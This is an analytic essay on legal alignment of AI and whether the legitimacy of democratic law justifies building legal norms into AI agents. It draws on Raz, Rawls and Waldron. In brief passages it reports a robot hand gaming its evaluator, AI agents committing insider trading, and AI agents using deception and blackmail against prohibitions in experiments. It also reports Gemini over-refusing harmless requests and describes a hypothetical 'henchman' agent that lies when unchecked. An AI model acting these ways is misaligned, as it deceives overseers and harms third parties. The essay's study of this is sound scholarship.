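# Whether the legitimacy of law can justify building legal norms into AI systems

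## What it means to build law into an AI system

Building law into an AI system means taking deliberate steps to make its behaviour conform to legal norms. These steps include writing code, choosing training data, drafting instructions and screening the system's output, and some writers call all of them encoding. Since 2022 a small group of legal scholars and AI researchers has proposed doing this on a large scale, so that an AI system would refuse to commit fraud or break into a computer even when its user asks. They argue, in part, that democratically made law has a better claim to govern conduct than values picked by a company. That argument is hard to test until the proposal is clear, and people use the same words for several different proposals.

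### An agent, its principal and a contract

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions in pursuit of a goal, such as browsing the web, sending messages, filling in forms, paying for things and running software. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of the proposal, reserves the word "agent" for systems that can do anything at a computer as competently as a human expert, but the broader definition above is enough for most purposes. The agent's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts.

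Suppose the manager of a small paving firm tells an AI agent to win a town's contract for resurfacing its roads. While drafting the bid, the agent finds that the tender asks for a current safety certificate and that the firm's has lapsed. The agent could tell the manager and risk losing the job, or it could write in the bid that the certificate is current, which would be fraud.

Which of these it does depends on what its developers have aligned it to. An agent has intent alignment if it reliably does what its principal intends. Such an agent reports the lapse if its manager is honest, because the manager would want that, but lies if its manager is dishonest. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that would lie for its principal an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its principal and concerned with legal prohibitions only as risks to that principal. A henchman would leave out the lie if the town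 checks certificates and the firm would have to pay damages, but would include it if nobody checks.

Value alignment adds moral constraints that the principal cannot override, and the developer usually chooses them. A value-aligned agent might refuse to lie for either manager. It might also refuse some lawful work, such as a bid to pave a casino's car park, if its developer disapproved of gambling. Developers set out such choices in a model specification, a written statement of how their models should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version a constitution.

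A law-following AI stays loyal, but only within the law. It refuses the false certificate, whoever asks for it, but still bids for the casino car park. O'Keefe and colleagues describe legality as a side constraint on the agent's loyalty, meaning that it limits how the agent may try to win the contract and is not traded off against winning. But they do not want agents to obey every law, and they care most about the core of criminal and constitutional law and about basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). They are also open to agents taking some legal risk. They are most confident about agents that exercise government power, and much less confident about agents that bid for paving work.

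### Three uses of law

The most familiar approach is to use law to regulate the companies that make and use AI, through measures such as the European Union's AI Act, audits, licences and ordinary liability for harm. In the paving case, the town sues the firm, and the firm perhaps sues the developer. None of this requires the agent to process any law. A developer worried about lawsuits might build law into the system, or might buy insurance. In their survey *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) distinguish regulation from what they call legal alignment, the research field that uses legal rules, methods and concepts to design the systems themselves. They think the two support each other, but insist that legal alignment is no substitute for making companies pay for harm. Current law places no duties on AI systems, so for now regulation always works through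 people and firms.

Law can also serve as information about what people want. *Law Informs Code* (Nay 2023) develops this idea from a difficulty in machine learning. To train an agent by reward, a developer would ideally specify how good each possible action is in each possible situation. Because nobody can do this for more than a small fraction of cases, the developer rewards a proxy for what people want and hopes that the agent will choose well in new situations. In Nay's example of how this fails, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball while a human evaluator watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the evaluator and so earned the reward.

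The parties to a contract cannot list every contingency either, so they rely on standards such as reasonableness, or on fiduciary duty (the duty to act in another person's interest). Courts have worked out what these mean case by case. Nay proposes that AI systems learn from this material how people convey goals they cannot fully spell out, and learn from public law what a society values. He contrasts this approach with "Law Governs Code", his label for enforcing law on AI systems or the people behind them. In the paving case, a system that had learned how courts read instructions would have good evidence that "win the contract" does not mean "bid one dollar".

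A system can use information of this kind without being committed to obeying the law. An agent could learn from the law of fraud that people strongly object to being lied to, give that fact some weight, and still lie to win a large enough contract.

O'Keefe and colleagues defend the third use, law as a constraint the system will not cross. Kolt and colleagues describe a version in which the system behaves as if it were a human being subject to the law, whether or not that law actually applies to it. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin 2026) reproduces a decision procedure that O'Keefe sketched in 2022. If an action is clearly illegal, the agent does not take it. If the action may be illegal, the agent presents the facts to a "Counselor", either a human lawyer or another AI system, gets an opinion on the likely legal consequences, weighs those against the benefit to its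 principal, and decides. Otherwise it goes ahead. So the constraint is absolute only for clear cases. The false certificate is a clear case, but a bid that boasts of the firm's "strong safety record" might not be, and there the agent's reasoning comes rather close to the henchman's calculation. How much the constraint rules out therefore depends on how much conduct counts as clearly illegal.

### Boeglin's law-first approach

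Boeglin's own proposal cuts across the last two uses. He complains that earlier writers treated law as an umpire, calling foul when a system misbehaves, and neglected its possible role as a coach, a source of good solutions for the system to imitate. He divides alignment into four problems and finds legal doctrine for each:

- Control is the problem of getting a system to take on human objectives while leaving it enough freedom to pursue them. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, limits an agent to what it can reasonably infer that its principal wants done. Our paving agent may prepare a bid; it may not mortgage the firm's trucks to finance one.
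- Orientation concerns whose objectives count. The duty of loyalty points the agent toward the paving firm, and away from any interest its developer might have in the deal.
- Divination is Boeglin's name for working out what people want from what they say and do. Contract law reads words in their context and in light of the parties' main purpose, so "win" means "win at a price the firm can live with".
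- Ethics covers what the system should refuse or prefer regardless of its instructions. Criminal and constitutional law supply most of the refusals, fraud and bribery among them.

Boeglin takes roughly the same approach as Nay to the first three problems, with far more legal doctrine, and is close to O'Keefe and colleagues on the fourth. But he explicitly distinguishes aligning a system with law from making it comply with law. An AI system can learn from criminal law how to behave even though nobody can prosecute it. He also accepts that a sensible system will sometimes take legal risks, and borrows the distinction between being "rule-guided" and "rule-governed" from the computer scientist Henry Prakken. Where legal norms provide no answer, he considers several fallbacks, including returning the ethical question to the human principal.

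These differences matter for any argument from legitimacy, meaning an institution's moral standing to make and apply binding rules. A developer can mine contract cases for evidence of how people word their wishes without granting those cases any authority. But if an agent overrides its own principal because an order is illegal, someone has to explain why the law should take priority. Nay's position doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because he recommends law as a source of information partly on the ground that citizens have endorsed it democratically.

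### How a norm gets in

Engineers have five main ways to build a norm such as "do not make false statements to win a contract" into an AI system, and they usually combine several.

The oldest method is hand-written code. A programmer writes a rule that blocks the bid if the certificate has expired. The rule is exact and easy to inspect, and it catches one kind of lie. But programmers can interpret even simple laws differently. Nay recounts an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each automated the enforcement of speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. Fraud is harder to code than a speed limit because it depends on what the speaker knew and what the listener would take the words to mean. Boeglin thinks hand-coding may still suit a few areas, such as parts of tax and property law, where the rules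 can be reduced to a complete decision tree.

The second route is training, which has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of text that includes statutes and court decisions. This gives it knowledge of fraud, including how to commit it. Fine-tuning then shapes what the model does with that knowledge. Developers may show it pairs of requests and good responses (supervised learning), or let it try a task and reward the better attempts (reinforcement learning). Both methods require somebody to know which response is right. Boeglin argues that this gives law an advantage over ethics, because law has a vast stock of decided cases and lawyers agree about legality more than people agree about morality. To support the second point, he notes that American federal appeals courts affirm over 90% of the trial court decisions they review. This is weaker evidence than it looks,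 because appeals courts defer to trial courts on many questions and so often affirm decisions they might not have reached themselves.

A written specification works partly through training. Human graders, or another AI model, score the system's outputs against the document, and the developer adjusts the system toward outputs that score well. Some systems also retrieve the document and reason about it before they answer. OpenAI's specification, for example, includes a one-line instruction to comply with applicable law, which leaves the model to work out what the law requires.

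The system prompt, which comes later still, is text that the developer or the business deploying the system places ahead of the user's instructions each time the system runs. Changing it requires no retraining. Boeglin suggests using instructions at this level to make a system determine whether it has entered a legal relationship, what duties it owes and to whom, whether its plan respects them, and whether it should consult a human lawyer. A related technique rewrites the user's request before the model receives it. Google used it to make its Gemini image generator depict groups of people as racially diverse, but in early 2024 Gemini also applied the instruction where it didn't fit, producing pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform.

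The output filter comes last. It is a separate program that checks the system's output before anyone receives it. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, sorts text by hazard, and Kolt and colleagues point out that such lists of hazards draw on legal categories like defamation and violent crime. Filters work best when the line between allowed and forbidden text is clear. In the paving bid, a filter would find a well-formed sentence stating that the firm's certificate is current, and it could not detect the lie unless it could look up the firm's records.

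### What language models changed

Until recently, most legal scholars who wrote about law-abiding machines had hand-written code in mind. O'Keefe and colleagues collect examples, including a 2019 article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observed that if a court ordered a robot not to consider race, someone would have to translate the order into code. The standard objection was therefore that conventional code cannot exercise the judgment that law requires. Law is open-textured, meaning that words like "reasonable" and "misleading" leave much to judgment in the particular case.

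Large language models learn from text and work in ordinary language, so they remove most of the need for translation. A model can read the fraud statute as written, search for amendments and recent cases, compare the draft bid with what it finds, and flag a doubtful sentence for a lawyer. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues propose agents that follow law in general and look up the particulars, rather than a list of commands for programmers to install and update.

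An AI system that understands a law may still break it, however. Kolt and colleagues note that existing tests mostly measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks, and that few measure whether an agent obeys the law while doing other work. For example, an agent that can write an excellent memo on procurement fraud could still file a false certificate. O'Keefe and colleagues point out more generally that current training methods offer no strong guarantee that a system will behave as its developers intended, whether they were aiming for lawful, ethical or merely helpful behaviour.

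### From 2022 to 2026

The idea that machines should obey laws goes back at least to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics in 1942, but the current proposal is much more recent. In spring 2022 O'Keefe published *Law-Following AI*, a series of four posts. He argued that highly capable agents with intent alignment alone would be lawless by default, and warned against relying on vicarious liability, the rule that makes one party answer for another's wrongs. Nay circulated the first version of his article the same year. The two meant different things by "law". Nay made democratic endorsement central, while O'Keefe's definition, which Nay quotes, required only "some defined set of human-originating rules", which could include a private code of conduct.

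By 2025, when O'Keefe and three co-authors published their article in the *Fordham Law Review*, the proposed rules came from actual legal systems, and democratic legitimacy had become one argument for choosing them. The article also asked lawmakers to impose duties directly on AI agents, which would make them "legal actors" without necessarily giving them any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examined the legal foundations and technical feasibility of that idea, using Spain's entities without legal personality as a comparison.

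The 2026 survey by Kolt and colleagues named the field and sorted its work into three pathways: using the content of legal rules, borrowing methods of legal interpretation, and copying legal structures such as agency. Boeglin's article appeared in June of that year. He and O'Keefe are both co-authors of the survey, and Boeglin thanks O'Keefe and the survey's two lead authors, Kolt and Caputo, for comments on his own article. The literature in favour of building in law still comes from a fairly small circle, so agreement within it should count for less than agreement among people working independently.

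## The argument from legitimacy, premise by premise

Defenders of the argument from legitimacy tend to run its steps together, sometimes within a single paragraph. Taken apart, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems need constraints beyond their users' instructions.
2. Those constraints should come from a source with legitimate standing over the people affected.
3. Democratically made law has that standing, and more of it than any available alternative.
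4. Law keeps that standing when it stops being a rule addressed to people and becomes part of a machine's design.
5. Therefore, developers should build democratically made law into AI systems.

A person can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, on the view that law is the right source of constraints but should apply to the people who make and use AI systems, not to the design of the systems. The argument's defenders also differ in how strong a claim they mean by "should" in the conclusion.

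### The Gemini dispute

The second premise became a public issue in February 2024 because of Google's Gemini image generator. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Semafor, 2024) reported that, besides the Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, the tool sometimes produced women or people of colour when users asked for Vikings or the Pope, and sometimes declined to depict white people. Google suspended the tool within weeks of its launch. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke".

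Fortune (2024) reported two different complaints about the pictures. Musk took them as evidence of a wider campaign against white people, while the pollster Nate Silver saw them as a warning about giving a lot of power to a few AI engineers. Only Silver's complaint supports the second premise, because it would apply equally to engineers with conservative opinions.

Google's own explanation was more mundane. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. Gemini misapplied that tuning, he wrote, and also became more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests.

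If this account is right, the episode was partly a failure of intent alignment, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, because Gemini did things Google did not want. That makes it an awkward example of a company imposing its values. But Google deliberately chose the default for football players, and chose it for every user.

Building in law would have solved only part of this problem. A request for a picture of a white couple is lawful, so a system constrained only by the law and its user's wishes would have drawn one. A request for football players doesn't specify their ethnicity, and it is hard to think of a statute that would settle it, so the developer has to pick a default.

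O'Keefe and colleagues nonetheless take the wider worry seriously. They cite studies in which the political views chatbots express fall closest to the centre left, and a January 2025 executive order calling for American AI systems "free from ideological bias". They add that critics further to the left often make similar charges, and that Google's tuning was meant to correct the sort of bias those critics had described. They think people in a pluralistic society will inevitably object when a widely used system reflects one faction's values.

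### Three versions of the argument

O'Keefe and colleagues give the most compact version of the argument after discussing the Gemini dispute. They argue that intent alignment is not enough, because principals range "from angels to devils", and that developers are too narrow a group to choose the additional constraints for everyone. AI systems therefore need constraints that are stronger than their principals' intentions and more legitimate than their developers' values. Law qualifies, they argue, because in a republic it has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". They cite judicial review, the independence of the courts, and the need for a new law to pass several elected bodies. They then move straight to the legitimacy of building law into AI systems, leaving the fourth premise implicit.

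They concede that the moral legitimacy of law "is not perfect" and that the phrase "in a republic" leaves out much of the world. They also accept that many immoral actions are legal, often rightly, and that law sometimes compels people to support things they find immoral, such as a government programme funded by their taxes.

Nay fills in the premises differently in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*. He worries that an AI system following one user's instructions may serve that person well but everyone else badly, particularly if that person is powerful. He also worries that nobody has settled whose ethics developers should use or who gets a say. He argues that law helps with both problems because it is "the most democratic encapsulation of the norms and values of the governed".

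This is a claim about law as a record of people's views. Suppose a legislature follows every proper procedure and passes a statute that most citizens dislike. O'Keefe and colleagues can still point to where the statute came from. For Nay, the statute is an inaccurate record, though law is usually a reliable one, and he wants researchers to work out how to weight legal texts by how well they express current views, with allowance for historical injustices. But Nay needs almost no further argument for the fourth premise, because a record does not become less accurate when a machine reads it.

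Nay concedes that law reflects the history of political power within a society and leaves out many moral views, so AI systems will need some ethics where the law has gaps or is prejudiced. Because public law consists mostly of prohibitions, he is also unsure how far it can guide an AI system in choosing which goals to pursue on society's behalf.

Kolt and colleagues put more weight on procedure. In a democracy, people can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries, and many officials must give reasons for their decisions. AI developers, by contrast, mostly write their specifications without meaningful public participation. Outsiders also cannot inspect many of the leading reward models, which score a system's answers during training.

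The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Kolt and colleagues describe lawmaking as it works "ideally", "at least in principle" and "when operating properly", but describe developers as they actually behave. Actual legislatures would probably still be more open than actual companies, though by a smaller margin. In any case, Kolt and colleagues conclude only that law sets a lower bound on acceptable behaviour, since it covers just a small part of what a community values.

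### What the argument might establish

The three versions aim at different targets. It helps to separate four conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

- Building law in is permitted. A developer that does so wrongs nobody.
- Building law in is preferable to building in the developer's own values.
- Building law in is required. A developer that leaves law out acts wrongly, or the state may compel it to put law in.
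- Building law in is enough. An AI system that follows the law needs no other constraints beyond its user's instructions.

These authors all accept that building law into AI systems is permitted, and they hardly need an argument from legitimacy for that. A hardware shop doesn't need a democratic mandate to refuse to sell a crowbar to a man who says he plans a burglary.

Nay defends the claim that law is preferable, as do O'Keefe and colleagues. Nay wants law as the core framework, with ethics as "a complementary, secondary effort". O'Keefe and colleagues hold that law should be the primary focus wherever intent alignment falls short, though when they explain what this means, they ask only for more research on AI systems aligned to law.

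O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that building law into AI systems should be required in high-stakes settings, above all in government, but they base this mainly on the danger of lawless agents and only secondarily on legitimacy. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe and ethical AI, which amounts to a moral requirement. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) considers a legal requirement. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 does not list obedience to law among its "hard constraints", and Kolt suggests that governments could mandate documents that steer AI agents toward legal compliance more explicitly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that nothing in principle rules out requiring every such constitution to open with a section that overrides the rest. Kolt proposes law as a candidate for that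 section.

None of them thinks that law is enough. O'Keefe and colleagues come closest, predicting in a footnote that law-following constraints would solve most of the problems that value alignment is meant to solve. Kolt is more doubtful about advanced systems. Legislators wrote existing law with people and human organisations in mind, so billions of AI agents might each make small, lawful decisions that are harmless individually but do serious damage together.

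The four premises best support the claim that law is preferable, since the third premise compares law with its rivals. A defender who wants to show that building law in is required needs a strong version of the first premise, on which leaving the constraint out wrongs somebody. No version of the premises would show that law is enough, because a source of norms can have better standing than any other and still leave most conduct unregulated.

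### Whether liability would do instead

Ordinary liability might make the first premise unnecessary. If the paving firm has to pay whenever its agent lies to the town, the firm has a reason to choose an honest agent and to instruct it honestly.

O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this will work. Victims may never discover what an AI agent did, especially if the agent is good at deception, and those who do may be unable to prove that it caused their loss. A company can arrange its finances so that a court has little money to take. Most importantly, in their view, immunity rules shield governments and officials from many lawsuits. If a government department's AI agent searches citizens' messages illegally, the citizens may have nobody to sue.

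Legislatures can change immunity rules, which weakens the immunity point. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen. A legislature willing to require law-following design could presumably do that too. The better objection to relying on liability in government is that damages come after the harm, and officials who have used AI agents to hold on to power illegally are unlikely to pay them.

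Another difficulty is that liability works by changing what principals want, and some agents may break the law against their principals' wishes. O'Keefe and colleagues note that, with current training methods, even a principal who sincerely wants a law-abiding agent may not get one. There is already some evidence of this. Kolt and colleagues point out that some AI systems have engaged in insider trading in experiments. Hernandez Delgado cites 2025 experiments by Anthropic in which AI agents used deception and blackmail without being told to, and often despite explicit prohibitions.

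This evidence supports the first premise but somewhat weakens the proposal, because nobody yet knows how to give AI systems the constraints they may need. If an agent ignores an explicit prohibition on blackmail, its developer has little reason to expect it to follow a general instruction to obey the law. Hernandez Delgado concludes that the hard part is getting an agent to act reliably on any constraint, legal or ethical.

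A defender of liability can reply, probably correctly, that developers who have to pay for their agents' crimes will work hard to prevent them. Nay counts this in law's favour, since companies anxious about being sued will find law-informed AI easier to justify commercially than AI trained to be as moral as possible. But liability then works by leading developers to build law into their agents. It may also lead them to build henchmen, which would reduce a firm's legal bills about as well as law-following agents would.

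The first premise is therefore fairly secure for government agents and for agents that act with little supervision. It is less secure for a closely watched agent at a solvent paving firm, because anyone it harms can find out what happened and sue.

### Whether the source of a norm matters

Opponents of the second premise can say that a norm should be judged by whether it is right. A rule against lying in tenders is a good rule whether a parliament or a software company wrote it. If a developer finds the right norms, it is not obvious why anyone should care that nobody elected the developer.

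Two of Nay's six reasons for preferring law to ethical theory bear directly on legitimacy. Nay argues that even if developers agreed on the correct ethical theory, they would have no way of getting everyone else to accept it and no accepted procedure for revising it as moral views changed. Law has both, in Nay's view, because citizens broadly accept the institutions that make it and can take their complaints to elected representatives.

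This does not show that the source always matters. Almost everybody agrees that fraud is wrong, and the town would be no worse off if the paving firm's agent had learned honesty from a company document. The source matters when people disagree and somebody has to settle the question for all of them. In a case that Kolt and colleagues describe for another purpose, a user tells an AI system to work out from public information who runs an anonymous social media account. People who reason carefully about privacy will disagree about whether the system should comply. If the developer decides, one company's view of privacy governs everyone who has such an account. Telling the developer to do what is right doesn't help, because people disagree about what is right.

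Opponents can still reply that a legislature's decision about privacy deserves respect only because legislators have heard from more people than a company has and so are more likely to be right. Nay could accept this, since he values law as a record. But O'Keefe and colleagues need the source of a rule to count in its favour apart from its merits, a feature philosophers call content-independence. Whether a source counts in this way depends on what legitimacy is.

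A second objection to the premise is that customers can choose among competing products. Nobody elects newspaper editors either, but readers who dislike a paper's politics can buy another one, and customers who dislike Gemini's values can use a different chatbot.

The main reply is that the people who need protection are often not the customers. Nay points out that some people will want an AI system in order to harm others. The town did not choose the paving firm's agent, and a dishonest firm would shop around for one willing to lie. Competition also offers less choice than one would expect from the number of products. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a few companies dominate large-scale AI development, and Kolt warns that agents that look different may share the quirks of the same underlying model.

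O'Keefe and colleagues leave room for consumer choice above the legal minimum. They suggest that if law covered the most serious harms, developers and users could create agents with more varied values than they do now. A religious charity and a casino could each have an agent that suited it, as long as neither agent would commit fraud.

So the second premise is strongest where an AI system affects people who did not choose it and who disagree about how it should treat them. Neither of the standard examples fits this description well. People disagreed about Gemini's pictures, but most of those who disliked them could get pictures elsewhere. Fraud harms people who had no choice, but hardly anyone disagrees about it, and a developer's own values would forbid it anyway. The anonymous account is a better example because its owner is not the customer and people disagree about the right answer.

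### Reasons for using law that do not depend on legitimacy

Even if the argument from legitimacy failed, developers might have good reasons to build legal norms into AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues list several as "procedural virtues". Lawyers largely agree that the law is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and decided cases. Legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and legal arguments are easier to assess than ethical ones. Courts can settle remaining disagreements about what a law means.

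Kolt and colleagues add that law is detailed, because courts have tested it against real disputes, and that it distinguishes between roles. An AI system that shops for a consumer would face different rules from one that works inside a government agency. Law also changes through amendment and reinterpretation, so a system that keeps up with it receives new norms that its developer doesn't have to invent. Most of Nay's other reasons for preferring law to ethics are similarly practical, including the stock of decided cases, which Boeglin also values.

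Hernandez Delgado doubts that clarity is much of an advantage. An AI agent that follows the letter of the law will look for whatever the wording does not forbid. An agent that follows the spirit must work out each law's purpose, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this takes moral and social reasoning, so that aligning AI to law "collapses back into value alignment". The worry is fair, but the conclusion is too strong. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent would need to reason about ethics to understand the law, but they mean descriptive reasoning about what a community's moral standards are. An agent that asks what a legislature meant by "misleading" can consult the text, the debates and earlier cases without having to decide for itself how much honesty people owe each other. Its answer may still be uncertain, but it has more guidance than an agent told only to be good.

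The more serious limitation is that these advantages are not unique to democratic law. A dictatorship can have a clear commercial code and competent commercial courts. A developer could also try to achieve the same advantages by writing a detailed specification, publishing its decisions in hard cases and revising the text every year. Kolt and colleagues observe that specifications are already becoming longer and more complex, but that the process of producing them is still very different from lawmaking. If only clarity and detail mattered, a good enough company code would do as well as a statute.

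Courts are the hardest of these advantages to copy. A developer could hire a panel of retired judges to rule on disputes about its specification. But the town that received the paving firm's bid never agreed to the panel and would have no particular reason to accept its rulings, even if they were excellent.

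## What makes law legitimate, and what legitimacy permits

A town would normally accept a ruling from a court but ignore one from a software company's panel of retired judges, even if the panel's ruling was better. Philosophers use the idea of legitimacy to explain the difference. The third premise is that democratically made law has more legitimacy than any available alternative. To assess this claim, we need to know where legitimacy comes from and what it allows an institution to do, and philosophers disagree about both.

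A hypothetical case makes their disagreements easier to follow. A statute forbids selling a person's health data without that person's consent. A data broker has offered to buy a small pharmacy's list of customers and their prescriptions, and the owner is thinking of telling her AI agent to close the sale.

### Legality, justice, effectiveness and belief

Legality is the easiest of these to separate from legitimacy. A general might seize power, declare his decrees to be law and issue the health-data ban. If the judges apply it, the ban is valid by every test the legal system has, whether or not he had any moral standing to issue it.

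Justice is harder to separate from legitimacy, because some philosophers define legitimacy as a minimum of justice. But suppose an elected parliament passes the ban after a fair vote and limits its protection to people with private insurance. The law is unjust to everyone else, yet many would still call it legitimate, since a parliament would soon have no standing left if every unjust law reduced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010, revised 2023), the political philosopher John Rawls held that unjust institutions can be legitimate and that just institutions always are. Philip Pettit, another political philosopher, rejects the second claim because he thinks a state can impose a perfectly just order in the wrong way and so lack legitimacy. An AI company that imposed an ideal privacy rule on a whole country would have a similar problem.

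An institution can also be effective without being legitimate. A militia that controls a valley could stop pharmacists from selling medical records by threatening to shoot them. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that anyone able to keep order and protect people deserved their obedience. Most later philosophers have also asked what entitles such a militia to give orders.

Perceived legitimacy is also different. If all of a kingdom's subjects believe that God appointed the king, his perceived legitimacy is as high as it can be, but he may have no actual legitimacy if God did not appoint him.

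### Why people obey

Social scientists mostly study perceived legitimacy. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber asked when and why people obey a state. He named three grounds: tradition, the personal charisma of a leader, and belief in the validity of legal rules. Weber thought that such beliefs make a social order more stable than self-interest or habit can. For example, a pharmacist who obeys the ban on selling the list only because an inspector might visit may sell it once inspections stop.

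Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, studied why Chicago residents comply with the law. He interviewed 1,575 of them by telephone in 1984, and a random 804 of those again a year later, about their views of the police and courts, their dealings with them, and how far they complied with the law. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were more likely to comply. In a later summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler ranked people's own moral views as the strongest influence on compliance, followed by perceived legitimacy and then the risk of being caught.

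Tyler also found that perceived legitimacy depends heavily on whether people think the authorities use fair procedures. He interviewed drivers at Chicago's traffic court, where judges often dismissed the case of anyone who turned up. The drivers left without a fine or a record, but they were angry because they had wanted somebody to hear their side.

Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, praised Tyler's study for using a random sample of a city, whereas others had used undergraduates in laboratories. The repeat interviews offer the study's best evidence about causes, but they are also its most fragile part. Only 291 people in the second round had dealt substantially with the police or courts, and other causal models might fit the data equally well. Hamilton also suspected that the findings might hold only in stable, fairly prosperous democracies, since a government facing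 food shortages may not keep its support by letting people speak freely about them. Tyler also relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and someone who believes strongly in obeying the law may be less willing to admit breaking it.

Even a flawless version of this study would show only what Chicagoans believed about their police, not what the police deserved. Writers on legal alignment do not always keep the two separate. Kolt and colleagues trace the advantages of legal alignment mainly to law's "public legitimacy". They describe the procedures behind law as ones that a political community "recognizes as legitimate", and cite Tyler's work there. A good opinion poll could show that a community recognizes its law as legitimate, but this would not establish the third premise.

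Perceived legitimacy may still matter to developers for practical reasons. Customers who trust their parliament will probably be less annoyed by an agent that refuses to break the law than by one that refuses to do something its manufacturer dislikes. But anyone who claims that the refusal to break the law has moral authority needs a normative theory of legitimacy to support the claim.

### Better conduct, or terms people could accept

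The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority normally has legitimate authority over someone if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out alone. He called this the normal justification thesis. It is part of his service conception of authority, which bases an authority's legitimacy on its usefulness to the people under it.

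The pharmacist has reasons to keep her customers' secrets even without a law, but she is badly placed to act on them because she can't tell what the broker will do with the list, whether somebody could put names back on anonymous records, or whether a ticked box amounts to consent. A legislature that has heard from doctors, patients and brokers may know. If it does, she will treat her customers better by obeying the ban than by judging each sale herself. The ban then replaces her own weighing of the reasons, even in the occasional case where it is mistaken. Raz called this pre-emption. If she reopened the question every time, she would lose the benefit of the legislature's knowledge.

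Before calling the ban binding, Raz would need to know how well the legislature and this pharmacist each understand the trade in health data. His answer could vary from person to person, since a privacy expert might be free to rely on her own judgement even if the pharmacist should defer to the legislature.

Raz's theory doesn't require laws to be made democratically, which makes it an awkward basis for the third premise. If a company's privacy team understood health data better than the legislature, the company might have the better claim to authority under his normal justification thesis. Law does have one advantage that expertise can't supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* explains that, for Raz, several different sets of rules could all be just, but people treat each other fairly only if they follow the same set. A company's policy on consent forms does little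 good if every other company has a different one. But this advantage depends on everyone following the rule, and a company with a large enough share of the market could get much of it too.

Critics have also complained that Raz leaves out any special bond between a government and the people it governs. The complaint is fair, because without such a bond a well-informed foreign parliament could have authority over the pharmacist merely because its privacy law was better than her own country's. Raz returned to the question in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) and considered whether consent or membership of a community might create that bond.

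Rawls was more concerned with how citizens of a free society, who disagree about religion and morality, can justify using the state to coerce one another. He held that they may do this only under a constitution "the essentials of which all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse". Reasonable citizens, in his sense, are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation that they can justify to others. The constitution can be legitimate without their actual agreement.

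This test applies mainly to the constitution, so Rawls would first ask whether reasonable citizens could endorse the constitution's essentials, and whether the legislature passed the ban in the way the constitution requires. He would then ask whether the ban touches a basic liberty. The broker might argue that it does, because selling true information is free speech. If the broker is right, officials should defend the ban with reasons that do not depend on a particular religion or philosophy of life. Otherwise, an ordinary vote is normally enough.

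Philosophers influenced by Rawls disagree about whether citizens must share the reasons for a law. Gerald Gaus and others think it is enough if people converge on the law for reasons of their own. A Catholic might support the ban because she regards the body as sacred, a libertarian because he regards his medical records as property, and a doctor because she fears that patients will stop telling her the truth.

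Whether reasonable people would agree depends on who counts as reasonable. The encyclopedia's entry on authority describes a dilemma: a demanding standard may produce agreement, but only by excluding those who would have objected, while a loose standard includes them and loses the agreement. Rawls tried to reduce the difficulty by asking people to set aside principles that others do not share. But someone who thinks justice means rewarding people as they deserve will then live under institutions that ignore what she takes to be justice. The argument from legitimacy faces the same difficulty, because its defenders recommend law for exactly the questions on which people disagree.

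### An equal say

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron and the political philosopher Thomas Christiano assume that citizens will keep disagreeing about justice. Citizens still need common rules about property, schools and medical records, and some will think the rules unjust whatever they are. They argue that the fair response is to give everyone an equal say and abide by the result. On this view, a pharmacist who votes against a ban on selling patient data, loses, and sells the data anyway is claiming more say than her neighbours have. Peter Singer, who made a similar argument in 1974, compared such a person to a dictator.

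Waldron bases the equal say on respect for other people's opinions, and Christiano bases it on equal concern for their interests. Christiano also argues that a fair vote should take priority over a just outcome, because justice has to be visible to the people living under it. Since they disagree about outcomes, no policy will look like equal treatment to all of them, but they can all see that each person had one vote.

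Waldron and Christiano would examine how the ban passed to decide whether it binds the pharmacist. They would ask whether every adult had a vote and a roughly equal chance to take part in the debate, and whether data brokers had paid for half the legislature's election campaigns. Christiano would also check that the ban itself did not deny anyone basic rights. Neither would need to know whether the ban was good policy.

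This fits the third premise best because it explains why a legislature has a standing that a company lacks, however clever the company's staff are. But it applies most directly to legislatures, and much of the law an AI system would have to follow comes from regulators and courts. The encyclopedia's entry on authority suggests that the authority of courts and administrators may rest more on the results they achieve. So if a regulator later decides that "health data" includes the step count from a watch, the pharmacist's equal vote does not fully explain why she should accept that decision.

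David Estlund, another political philosopher, objected that flipping a coin is also fair. Nobody thinks a coin flip could make the health-data ban binding. Christiano can reply that a coin gives everyone an equal chance but no say. Estlund concluded that people also care whether a procedure tends to find good answers. He requires a procedure to do better than chance and to be the best available, or close to it. That judgement must also be defensible in terms acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes only unreasonable ones.

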